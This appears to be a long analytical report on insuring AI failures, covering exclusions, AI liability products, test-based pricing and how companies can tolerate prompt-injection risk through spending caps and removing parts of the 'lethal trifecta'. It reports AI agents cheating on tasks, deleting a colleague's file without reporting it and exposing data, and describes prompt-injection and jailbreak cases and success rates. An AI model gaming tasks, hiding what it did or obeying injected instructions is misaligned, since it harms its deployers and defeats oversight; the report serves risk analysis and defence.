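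Property insurers had been exposed to a huge cyber loss that many of them had never priced. The industry uses the term "silent cyber" for this exposure, which arises when a policy might cover cyber losses because it does not clearly include or exclude them. In 2019 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share large risks, told its members to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. The change began with property policies in January 2020 and reached the remaining types in 2021. Customers gained certainty, but many lost cover because insurers could comply by excluding cyber losses. Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI for similar reasons.

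Since 31 March 2023, Lloyd's has required new and renewed standalone cyber policies to exclude, at a minimum, state-backed attacks that seriously damage another state's ability to function. A policy must also make clear whether it covers computers outside the country under attack, such as those in Merck's American offices in 2017.

These exclusions depend on establishing who was responsible. Britain and the United States did not publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. A company with no working computers cannot wait that long to learn whether its insurer will pay. Identifying the attacker could be even harder after a prompt injection, because anyone can hide instructions in an email and the text may contain no clue to its author.

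Chubb's terms for widespread events avoid part of this problem because they depend on how far an attack has spread. Customers choose a separate limit, deductible and share of the loss for attacks or failures that affect many companies through the same software or service, and Chubb lists NotPetya as an example. The insurer can limit its total exposure without proving who launched the attack, and the customer knows in advance how much cover it has. For AI, this approach would treat a leak from one company's assistant differently from a fault that made thousands of assistants leak in the same week.

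## Whether insurers can price AI failures today

Lloyd's dealt with silent cyber cover by telling insurers to state whether each policy covered cyber losses. Insurers are now taking a similar approach to AI losses, selling products that explicitly cover them and adding exclusions to other policies. Pricing the losses they do cover is harder because they have few past claims to learn from and a developer can change an insured model mid-policy.

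### What insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material up to May 2026. Fourteen of the 26 advertise AI cover, six are older kinds of policy such as cyber insurance, and six are exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations:

| Public position | Combinations | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cover | 243 | 17.0% |
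| Silent coverage | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| Not relevant, or no public position | 969 | 67.8% |

Slightly more than half of the combinations where insurers take any position are affirmative. But these figures measure advertised cover, not paid claims. If a product page mentioned hallucination, the coders recorded affirmative cover without seeing the contract. Leung and colleagues therefore call their affirmative count an upper bound.

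Exclusions in the contract can remove much of the cover that the product page advertises. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including its hallucinations, so that a fault in one provider's model does not produce claims from thousands of customers. Under such a policy, a company insured against hallucinations might be paid only if its own software had caused the error.

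The count probably understates exclusions. Leung and colleagues recorded only three threats as excluded by a standard form from Verisk, a company that writes policy wording for American insurers, compared with 39 for a form from the insurer W. R. Berkley. They acknowledge that Verisk's form, read broadly, would exclude many more. If it excluded 39 as well, total exclusions would rise from 91 to 127, equal to the number of silent combinations.

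Each combination also counts equally, however much business it represents. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention AI. Affirmative cover is therefore widely marketed but still a small part of what insurers might have to pay.

Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers:

1. **Affirmatively insured.** These include hallucination, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information, and model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions depart from its training data.
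2. **Silent.** Older policies might pay for these, depending on how a court reads them. Examples are employees using AI tools without permission and attacks that run up a company's AI bill.
3. **Actively excluded.** Some insurers have removed AI losses from particular policies, such as those for architects and engineers who use AI to produce drawings.
4. **Outside conventional insurance.** This tier contains the lethal trifecta, the failure of a model on which many companies depend, and "AI-washing", in which a company misleads investors about its AI. Insurers have long refused to cover deliberate deception of that kind.

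A company whose policy excludes losses from hallucination may be able to insure them elsewhere, since eight products are advertised as covering them. No product in the survey expressly covers or excludes the lethal trifecta, although eight are advertised as covering the leaks of sensitive information that it makes possible.

### The main products

The best-known products differ in what makes them pay:

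| Product | Available since | What triggers a payment | Highest limit reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | An AI system performs worse than its seller guaranteed | Set for each guarantee |
| Armilla AI Liability | April 2025 | Liability for a model's errors or an agent's failures | $25 million |
| AIUC AI Liability | July 2025 | Losses from an agent's hallucinations, copyright infringement or data leaks | $50 million |
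| Testudo AI Liability | January 2026 | Liability for AI errors, mainly at mid-sized companies | No figure listed |

With aiSure, the seller of an AI system promises its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re backs the promise. Suppose a seller guarantees that its system will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, but the system catches only 90%. The seller owes its customers compensation, which Munich Re funds up to the agreed limit. Both sides can measure the shortfall, so nobody has to prove that the seller was careless. Liability policies generally require a claim against the policyholder, which can lead to a long argument over fault.

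Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, which design and sell policies on behalf of the insurers that pay the claims. Such agents usually earn a commission, so a bad decision may cost them less than it costs the insurer. Unless the agent's contract makes it share the losses, this weakens the argument that insurers judge AI safety better than auditors because they have more to lose.

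AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Trout and colleagues describe the audit they think this market needs. The first round checks technical safeguards such as output filters, working practices such as when a person takes over from the agent, and legal terms. The customer then has time to fix any problems before a second round. Testers repeat their attacks and performance tests about every quarter, and auditors repeat the full review each year. A customer that doesn't fix problems pays more or loses its cover. Trout and colleagues say some standards already work this way.

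Passing an audit shows that a company met the standard at the time, but it doesn't show how much the company will lose. Two certified companies can present very different risks. Trout and colleagues contrast two agents built on the same model with the same safeguards, one trading shares for a broker and the other summarising documents inside a law firm.

### The spread of exclusions

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers base their policies. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages their property or, for example, defames them. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

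- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers finished products and work.

The forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that lets a whole batch of defective products leave a factory. It is unclear whether the exclusion would apply, because the system writes nothing but an insurer might argue that each "pass" is a response. Even with a clear definition, insurers and policyholders could dispute how much a model had to contribute to a loss, for example if an employee used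 it to draft a safety manual and then rewrote most of the text.

W. R. Berkley's exclusions are broader. One, filed in late 2025, removes AI losses from policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and people who manage money for others. Another, filed separately for general liability and other policies, excludes harm from the use, deployment or development of AI.

American insurers adopted the exclusions during 2026, though how widely is uncertain. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. By September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) put the number of affected general liability policies in the thousands, which is probably still a small share of all such policies. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't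 covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes.

Rosanes also reported that no "admitted" product replaced the lost cover. States license admitted insurers and usually have a fund to pay claims if one fails. A company that buys AI cover from a non-admitted insurer may not have that protection.

### Losses without an attacker

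Cyber insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording, but most are clarifying how existing cover applies instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

A cyber policy usually pays after a security event, such as an outsider breaking into a server, but an AI agent can cause the same damage with access its owner gave it. Claims Journal describes a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company has suffered a data breach, but there was no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access when the agent began its work.

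Prompt injection is a less extreme version of this problem. The Copilot attacks involved an attacker, but the assistant read the files with permissions it already had. Leung and colleagues say it is open to dispute whether such an attack counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. They expect cyber policies to remain the main source of cover for prompt injection, with AI policies covering errors that cyber policies do not.

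QBE covers AI-related events that lead to a conventional cyber incident. That would probably include the repair agent's data breach, because coverage would depend on the result. It would help less if an agent ordered 10,000 spare parts when the company needed 100, because no data would have leaked and every system would still be running. Claims Journal reports that when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may classify that as a non-cyber event. An AI liability policy may not pay either, because the company has harmed only itself.

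Insurers could close this gap by listing the agent actions they cover, such as unauthorised purchases or deletion of files, with a coverage limit for each. They would also have to decide what counts as a mistake. If a company tells an agent to buy shares and the price falls, the insurer will not want to pay for a decision that merely turned out badly. A written spending limit or list of permitted actions would help, because both sides could check whether the agent had gone beyond it.

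Some customers may not know which of their policies still cover AI losses. Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Kenneally's company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, so it would benefit if they worried more about that risk. The trend she describes fits the evidence from general liability insurance better than the evidence from cyber insurance.

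### Pricing from tests

Insurers normally estimate next year's losses from past claims, but past AI failures can lead them to overestimate how often failures will happen and underestimate how much each will cost. AIUC compared the growth of reported incidents with the growth of AI use, and Trout and colleagues report that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. An insurer that still used the 2023 rate in 2025 would have expected about five times as many incidents as were reported. It might also have underestimated the cost of each one, since an early case involved an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy, while later ones include lawsuits over deaths. Trout and colleagues warn that the data is too noisy for strong conclusions, and the figures depend on what people choose to report.

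They propose using tests of the current system until better claims data exists. In simplified form, their formula is:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure. Insurers can estimate it from similar losses that did not involve AI, and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do as much damage as possible. They can estimate probability by running the system on realistic tasks and counting failures. Exposure is how much the customer uses the system, measured, for example, in conversations or model calls. The adjustments reflect the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation risk.

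Suppose a company's customer-service chatbot has one million conversations a year, and one in every 100,000 leads to an error that costs $5,000. The insurer should expect ten such errors and $50,000 in losses. If it aims for a loss ratio of 60%, leaving 40% of the premium for expenses and profit, it charges $50,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $83,000, which is roughly 8 cents a conversation.

Now suppose the developer updates the model and the error rate doubles. The premium was fixed at the start of the year:

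| When the error rate doubles | Expected errors | Expected loss | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | $50,000 | 60% |
| After six months | 15 | $75,000 | 90% |
| On the first day | 20 | $100,000 | 120% |

If the insurer's expenses are 30% of premiums, it loses money even when the update arrives halfway through the year. A new annual policy at the higher error rate should cost about $167,000. Charging per conversation would protect the insurer against heavier use of the chatbot, but not against a drop in its accuracy. To protect itself against less accurate updates, the insurer would need to retest the system after each one and have the right to change the price or require the customer to return to the old model.

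The insurer would be slow to notice the change from claims. In the month after the update, it should expect 1.7 costly errors instead of 0.8, a difference that could easily be masked by random variation. Some customers would also take months to complain.

Testing has the same problem because the errors are rare. A test of 1,000 conversations would probably find none before or after the update. With a million test conversations, the insurer would expect ten errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If it treated 16 or more errors as a warning, it would detect the doubling about 84% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. But the test would need as many conversations as the chatbot handles in a year, and someone would have to check the answers.

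In practice, testers would make failures easier to find by using fewer, harder conversations or by counting minor mistakes as well as costly ones. The insurer would then have to assume how often real customers ask such hard questions, or how many minor mistakes accompany each costly one. Only claims and incident records can show whether those assumptions are right, so test results cannot entirely replace claims data.

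### From a cheating rate to a claim

Tests can at least show that some models fail much more often than others. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests, on 1 December 2026. One of the tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged across 25 scenarios.

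*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, at 62.8% of runs, about 78 times the 0.8% rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

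An insurer should not charge 78 times as much for the worst model. First it would have to find out how often cheating leads to a claim. Imagine two companies that each give an agent 100,000 tasks a year, with an average claim of $5,000:

| | Model that cheats in 0.8% of runs | Model that cheats in 8.0% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 800 | 8,000 |
| Expected loss if one cheat in 1,000 leads to a claim | $4,000 | $40,000 |
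| Expected loss if one cheat in 100,000 leads to a claim | $40 | $400 |

The riskier model costs ten times as much in both cases, but the difference is $36,000 in the first and $360 in the second. Gray Swan's test cannot show which case is closer to reality. That depends on how often the company catches the cheating before it does damage, whether anyone suffers a loss that the policy covers, and whether the loss exceeds the deductible.

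User reports provide a little evidence on severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of AI agents misbehaving, which an AI classifier sorted by harm. About 41% of the reports described no real damage, 38% a recoverable loss, 17% damage that was expensive to fix, and 3.4% irreversible or critical harm. People rarely post about harmless shortcuts, so the share of all misbehaviour that causes serious harm is probably much lower than in these reports, and an insurer can't simply multiply Gray Swan's rates by 3.4%. Only 6% of the reports concerned reward hacking.

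The gap between models may also change outside the test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A company that uses such agents in teams could have far more cheating than a test of single agents suggests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a very different spread when it looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, so the worst of the five models cheated less than twice as often as the best. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. The two tests covered different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but an insurer's discounts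 would depend heavily on which one it used.

An average can also hide a risk that matters to one customer. If a model never cheated in 24 scenarios but cheated in 20% of runs in a 25th, its average would be 0.8%. A company whose agent mostly did the kind of work in the 25th scenario should pay a higher premium than a 0.8% rate would justify.

The ranking may still be useful. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the argument in its title. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. An insurer could reasonably ask more questions about an agent built on a model that cheats in half of its runs. Similarly, Trout and colleagues consider general benchmarks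 useful for sorting applicants and following trends, but less useful for pricing a specific system.

### Hidden differences and gamed tests

Insurers that ignore test results risk adverse selection, because companies can see their own complaints and conversation logs. In the chatbot example, an $83,000 premium is a bargain for a company that expects to lose $100,000 a year but poor value for one that expects to lose $25,000.

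Companies can differ greatly even when their models are equally capable. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several developers' models. The results varied widely, apparently because some developers had better safeguards.

Underwriters may also be too optimistic. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, and underwriters may have chosen better customers, though Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

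The best quarter of large cyber insurers had loss ratios about 29% below the market average, which has been cited as evidence that good underwriting pays. But choosing the best performers after the results are known guarantees a gap, even if they were only lucky. Evidence that the same insurers stayed in the top quarter from year to year would be more convincing.

Once test scores affect premiums, customers have a reason to improve the scores without reducing the risk. A company could turn on every safeguard for the test and relax them afterwards because they annoyed its users. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train their models on them. An insurer could also test the live system unannounced and require the customer to report any change to its model, instructions or permissions.

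Models can also distort test results by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of apparent passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% of tasks legitimately. An insurer that relied on the pass rate would have greatly overestimated the models' capabilities.

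The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the models' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. This suggests that a customer's instructions can matter as much as its choice of model, so an insurer should test the system with those instructions in place.

Model providers could help with monitoring, because their servers record which model version a customer uses, how often its agent takes important actions and how many requests the safety filters block. Trout and colleagues compare this to the devices that let car insurers track how a customer drives. Such monitoring would make changes harder to hide, but customers would have to agree to share the information, and providers might not want insurers to see how often their models fail.

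### The missing claims

None of the AI insurance products surveyed by Leung and colleagues has a published loss development triangle, the table insurers use to show how the cost of each year's claims grows as they are settled. As of May 2026, Armilla and AIUC had been selling this cover for less than two policy years. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018 but does not publish separate loss figures for it.

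Public incident records are a poor substitute. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues matched their 55 threats to 3,054 AI incidents reported from 2024 to 2026. Seven insurance products advertised cover for model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three advertised cover for deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. This mismatch may partly reflect which failures become public, since a fraud victim may call the police but a company whose forecasts become less accurate has little reason to tell anyone. Insurers therefore can't use public reports to check their prices, though the mismatch doesn't prove that they are covering the wrong risks.

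Trout and colleagues want American insurers to report to regulators how many AI policies they sell, the premiums they collect and their loss ratios, as they already do for cyber insurance. Those totals would show whether the market was profitable. To find out whether tests predict claims, insurers would also have to record each customer's test results before any loss, along with the model version and how much the customer used it.

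Insurers would need many customers to tell whether test scores predict claims. Suppose an insurer has 500 policyholders with good scores and 500 with poor scores, with expected annual claim rates of 2% and 4%. It would expect ten claims from the first group and 20 from the second. A gap that large would appear by chance about one year in ten even if the scores did not predict claims. With 1,000 policyholders in each group, the expected counts would be 20 and 40, and such a gap would appear by chance only about once in 70 years. A new AI insurer may take years to reach that size, and its customers will change models several times in the meantime. Several insurers that used the same tests and pooled their claims data could get an answer much sooner.

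## Which manipulability can be tolerated

A company can decide whether to tolerate a weakness before anyone can price it accurately, but it needs to know what an attacker would gain by exploiting it. Knowing whether an attacker could manipulate the model at all is less useful, because attackers can manipulate practically every assistant that reads text from strangers. The people who defend these systems expect that to remain true.

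### Whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever is typed into the form as data. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can mark outside text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but the model may still follow instructions in it.

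David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". He calls language models "inherently confusable" and tells security teams to treat the attack as a residual risk. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

OpenAI took a similar view two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for its user. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks. Its admission that prompt injection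 is unlikely to be fully solved is fairly credible, since a company that sells an AI browser has little reason to exaggerate the danger.

### How often attacks succeed

Success rates have fallen far since then. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for a model operating a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attack worked 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.54% of attempts worked against Claude Opus 5 in a test of screen use, and all the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios.

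Anthropic also compared models from several companies on 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan collected with government institutes and AI developers. The attacks are designed to make an agent leak or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

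Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while its competitors' models may have had theirs switched on. Repeated attempts are also not independent. If they were, a 3.1% success rate would become 38% after 15 attempts, nearly twice what Anthropic measured. Attacks probably almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others, so an insurer should ask for the rate over many attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

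The lowest figure comes from a test of web browsing. Anthropic combined Opus 5 with "auto mode", which checks incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The result is impressive, but 1,290 attempts are too few to establish that Opus 5 has solved prompt injection in browsers, as The Decoder suggested it may have. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of that size would still find no successes about 28% of the time. Anthropic ran the test twice, with the model's extended reasoning on and off, and at that rate both runs would find no successes about 8% of the time.

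A measured failure rate also depends on the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that broke an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections. That is a good result against an attacker the model was trained to resist, but the same model failed 3.1% of the time in Anthropic's comparison.

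More recent results vary in the same way. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for a newer model. The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside material such as web pages. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider during realistic business tasks, though PromptArmor sells protection against them. A company should therefore plan for a small share of attacks to succeed.

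### One weakness in two deployments

Suppose a company's agent reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. Attackers try 5,000 times a year to trick it into paying them, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The company should expect five successful attacks a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The table compares an agent whose permissions cap each loss at $2,000 with one that can move $5 million, assuming each successful attacker takes as much as the permissions allow.

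| | Loss capped at $2,000 | Agent can move $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes a year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one | 99% | 99% |
| Expected annual loss | $10,000 | $25 million |
| Loss in a year with ten successes | $20,000 | $50 million |
| Premium if 60% of it goes to claims | About $16,700 | About $41.7 million |

The model and its weakness are the same in both columns. The company in the first column could pay for its losses out of petty cash, while the one in the second would need to redesign its agent. The second company would probably shut the agent down after the first theft, which would already have cost it $5 million, so $25 million overstates its likely loss.

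A better model would not make the second deployment tolerable. If the success rate of manipulation fell tenfold to 0.01%, the company would still have a 39% chance of losing at least $5 million in a year. The company could bring its expected loss down to $10,000 in an afternoon by lowering the payment limit. To get the same reduction from a better model, the model would have to be 2,500 times harder to manipulate, and testers would need about 7.5 million attempts without a single success to show that with 95% confidence.

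The cap has to apply to the whole attack. If it covered only individual payments, an attacker could take $5 million in 2,500 payments of $2,000. The company could set a combined daily limit on payments to all new payees, and ordinary software outside the model should enforce it. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, an attacker who can override those instructions can override the limit too. David C similarly recommends focusing on fixed safeguards that restrict what a system can do, rather than relying on filters to keep hostile text away from it.

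### Five tests for a tolerable weakness

A spending cap limits how much money can be stolen, but manipulation can cause other kinds of harm. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) analyse a hospital assistant and judge an attack's impact by the attacker's goal. One injection might be a step towards leaking patients' records, changing medical advice or blocking access to the system. They also distinguish controls that make an attack harder from those that limit the damage. Letting the assistant open only one patient's file at a time would limit a leak, but would not prevent a dangerous dose recommendation for that patient.

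A company can therefore ask five questions about each thing an attacker might try to achieve:

1. **Is the loss from one attack capped?** The cap may be an amount of money, a number of records or a set of files.
2. **Can the company reverse the harm or pay for it?** A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but nobody can recall a leaked medical history.
3. **Will somebody notice quickly?** An agent that loses $2,000 a day costs $6,000 if the company notices after three days and $180,000 if it takes 90.
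4. **Are attacks largely independent?** Anthropic warns that one hostile instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it.
5. **Do the losses fall on the insured company, or on people who can claim from it?** Otherwise the company has little financial reason to prevent them, and insurance will not compensate the victims.

The caps and independence also appear among Berliner's criteria for insurable risks. The other questions matter even to a company that buys no insurance.

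The AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office is a good test case. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The table compares this case with an office assistant and with a much more dangerous kind of manipulation.

| | Vending machine agent | Assistant that reads all of a company's mail and files | Jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon |
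|---|---|---|---|
| Capped loss | Yes, at about the value of the stock and orders | Only if the company restricts which files it can open | No |
| Reversible or compensable | Yes, mostly with refunds | Partly, since money cannot make leaked data secret again | No |
| Noticed quickly | Probably, when someone checks the sales | Often not | Perhaps only after an attack |
| Independent | Yes, unless many machines run the same agent | Not if one email works on every customer's assistant | No, since many people can reuse a published jailbreak |
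| Victims insured or able to claim | Yes | The company is, but its clients may never learn of the leak | No, because damages could exceed what any developer can pay |

The vending machine's owner could reasonably leave it running while engineers worked on better safeguards, but the office assistant's owner can make the risk tolerable only by changing what the assistant can do.

### Removing part of the lethal trifecta

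The assistant's main problem is that it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the assistant to send out the private data. Showing the user a link to click can be enough to send it.

Willison describes a single connector that let AI assistants use GitHub, where programmers store code. An assistant could use it to read public bug reports posted by anyone, open private code, and propose changes that made the private material public. Suppliers have usually fixed such leaks quickly by blocking the route through which data escapes. They cannot do this for a customer who assembles an assistant from several companies' tools, and no supplier is responsible for that combination.

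Leung and colleagues therefore put the trifecta under the heading "controls, not coverage". They want a company to remove one of the three parts first, because buying insurance does not change how its assistant is set up. The invoice example supports their view. Insurance would replace an expected loss of $25 million with a premium of more than $40 million, whereas a payment limit would remove nearly all the loss.

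A company can choose which part to give up for each task:

| Part removed | How | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Let the agent browse without logging in to the user's accounts | Help with anything that needs those accounts |
| Untrusted content | Let the assistant read only messages written inside the company | Summaries of customers' and suppliers' emails |
| Outside communication | Block links and remote images, and have a person send every message | Speed, and replies outside working hours |

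OpenAI recommends browsing without logging in when a task does not need an account. David C relays a more flexible rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the assistant's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant could search company files on an employee's behalf, but would lose that access as soon as it opened a stranger's email. The assistant would remain more useful than under a permanent ban, provided that software outside the model tracks where each piece of text came from.

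The trifecta is a test for data theft, so a company that avoids it still has to look at every action its agent can take. The invoice agent can pay a thief without access to private data, and an agent that reads outside mail and can delete files could do serious damage without sending anything out.

### When the attacker chooses the model

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker has to manipulate whichever model the victim uses, so a company can protect itself by choosing one that is harder to manipulate. But someone who wants a model's help with a weapon can try them all and use the one that is easiest to manipulate.

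In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks in each of four leading models. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak in two of the models and estimated that finding one would cost over $14,000. For each of the other two, the cost was less than $300.

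These figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with the tools of FAR.AI, which says skilled attackers would probably do better. It tested a selection of known attacks, so the two strongest models may have weaknesses it did not look for. The gap is still large enough to show that developers with weaker defences could do much more. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has known defences that other developers already use.

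Even $14,000 is a small obstacle to a well-funded group, and the possible harm fails all five tests, so the usual argument for tolerating a weakness does not apply, however rarely the jailbreak works. One developer's safeguards also do limited good while a competitor's equally capable model remains easy to jailbreak, which is a reason for a minimum standard that covers every developer. FAR.AI has proposed one based on defences already in use.

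Most jailbreaks are much less serious. If a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to write a rude poem, the shop suffers some embarrassment but can carry on. A developer that spent as much on preventing this as on preventing help with weapons would be wasting money.

### When permissions or capabilities grow

A weakness that is tolerable today may not stay tolerable. A company might approve an agent with a $2,000 limit, then raise the limit to $20,000 without revisiting the original decision. By then its staff may depend on the agent, which makes restrictions harder to bring back. David C points out that websites had come to rely on SQL databases before most of them dealt with SQL injection, and a decade of data leaks followed. He fears the same pattern with AI.

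An agent's permissions can also grow when a vendor changes a default setting. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode the default in its coding tool, Claude Code, for several paid plans, so software now approves many actions that a person used to check. Given auto mode's results in the browser test, this may well be safer than relying on a tired employee to review each action. But a company that accepted the risk because a person would approve each action needs to reconsider that decision.

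A successful attack can do more harm when the model is more capable, even if its permissions stay the same. OpenAI says its automated attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks with tens or hundreds of steps, whereas earlier automated tests had mostly produced simple failures. A more capable model can also be easier to manipulate. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% of the time against the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. With auto mode on, no attacks succeeded against either model.

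Developers already adjust their own tolerance in this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company widened its safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. A new model can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but that without the usual safeguards it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

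The objection is a good reason to attach conditions to a decision to tolerate a weakness. The company should record the permissions, model and safeguards it assumed, and reassess when any of them changes:

| Trigger | What to work out again |
|---|---|
| The agent gains a tool, a data source or a higher spending limit | The largest loss from one attack, and whether the agent now has the whole trifecta |
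| The developer changes the model or its safeguards | The success rate in the company's own setup |
| The company removes a human approval step | How much an attacker could take before anyone noticed |
| Failed or blocked actions rise sharply | The expected number of attempts, since someone may be refining an attack |
| An attack succeeds, even harmlessly | The success rate and the time it took to notice |
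| Many other companies adopt the same agent | Whether one attack could hit all of them |
| Three months pass without any of these | Everything, in case a supplier changed something without saying so |

A company should also limit its total expected loss, because several small changes can add up. Suppose the owner of the capped invoice agent will accept an expected loss of $50,000 a year. The company would reach that limit if the success rate alone rose to 0.5%, the number of attempts alone rose to 25,000, or the cap alone rose to $10,000. If all three doubled, each would stay below its own threshold, but the expected loss would be $80,000.

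An insurer could write these triggers into the policy, for example by covering only the permissions that the customer had declared. But customers seldom know how many other companies use the same agent, so they can't be expected to report it. The agent's supplier and the developer of its model could count those companies much more easily.

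## Which failures insurance cannot absorb

An insurer that knows what every customer's AI agent is allowed to do may still not know how many customers could suffer a loss in the same week. Simultaneous losses are one of four reasons private insurance fails, and each reason needs a different remedy.

| Why cover fails | AI case | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
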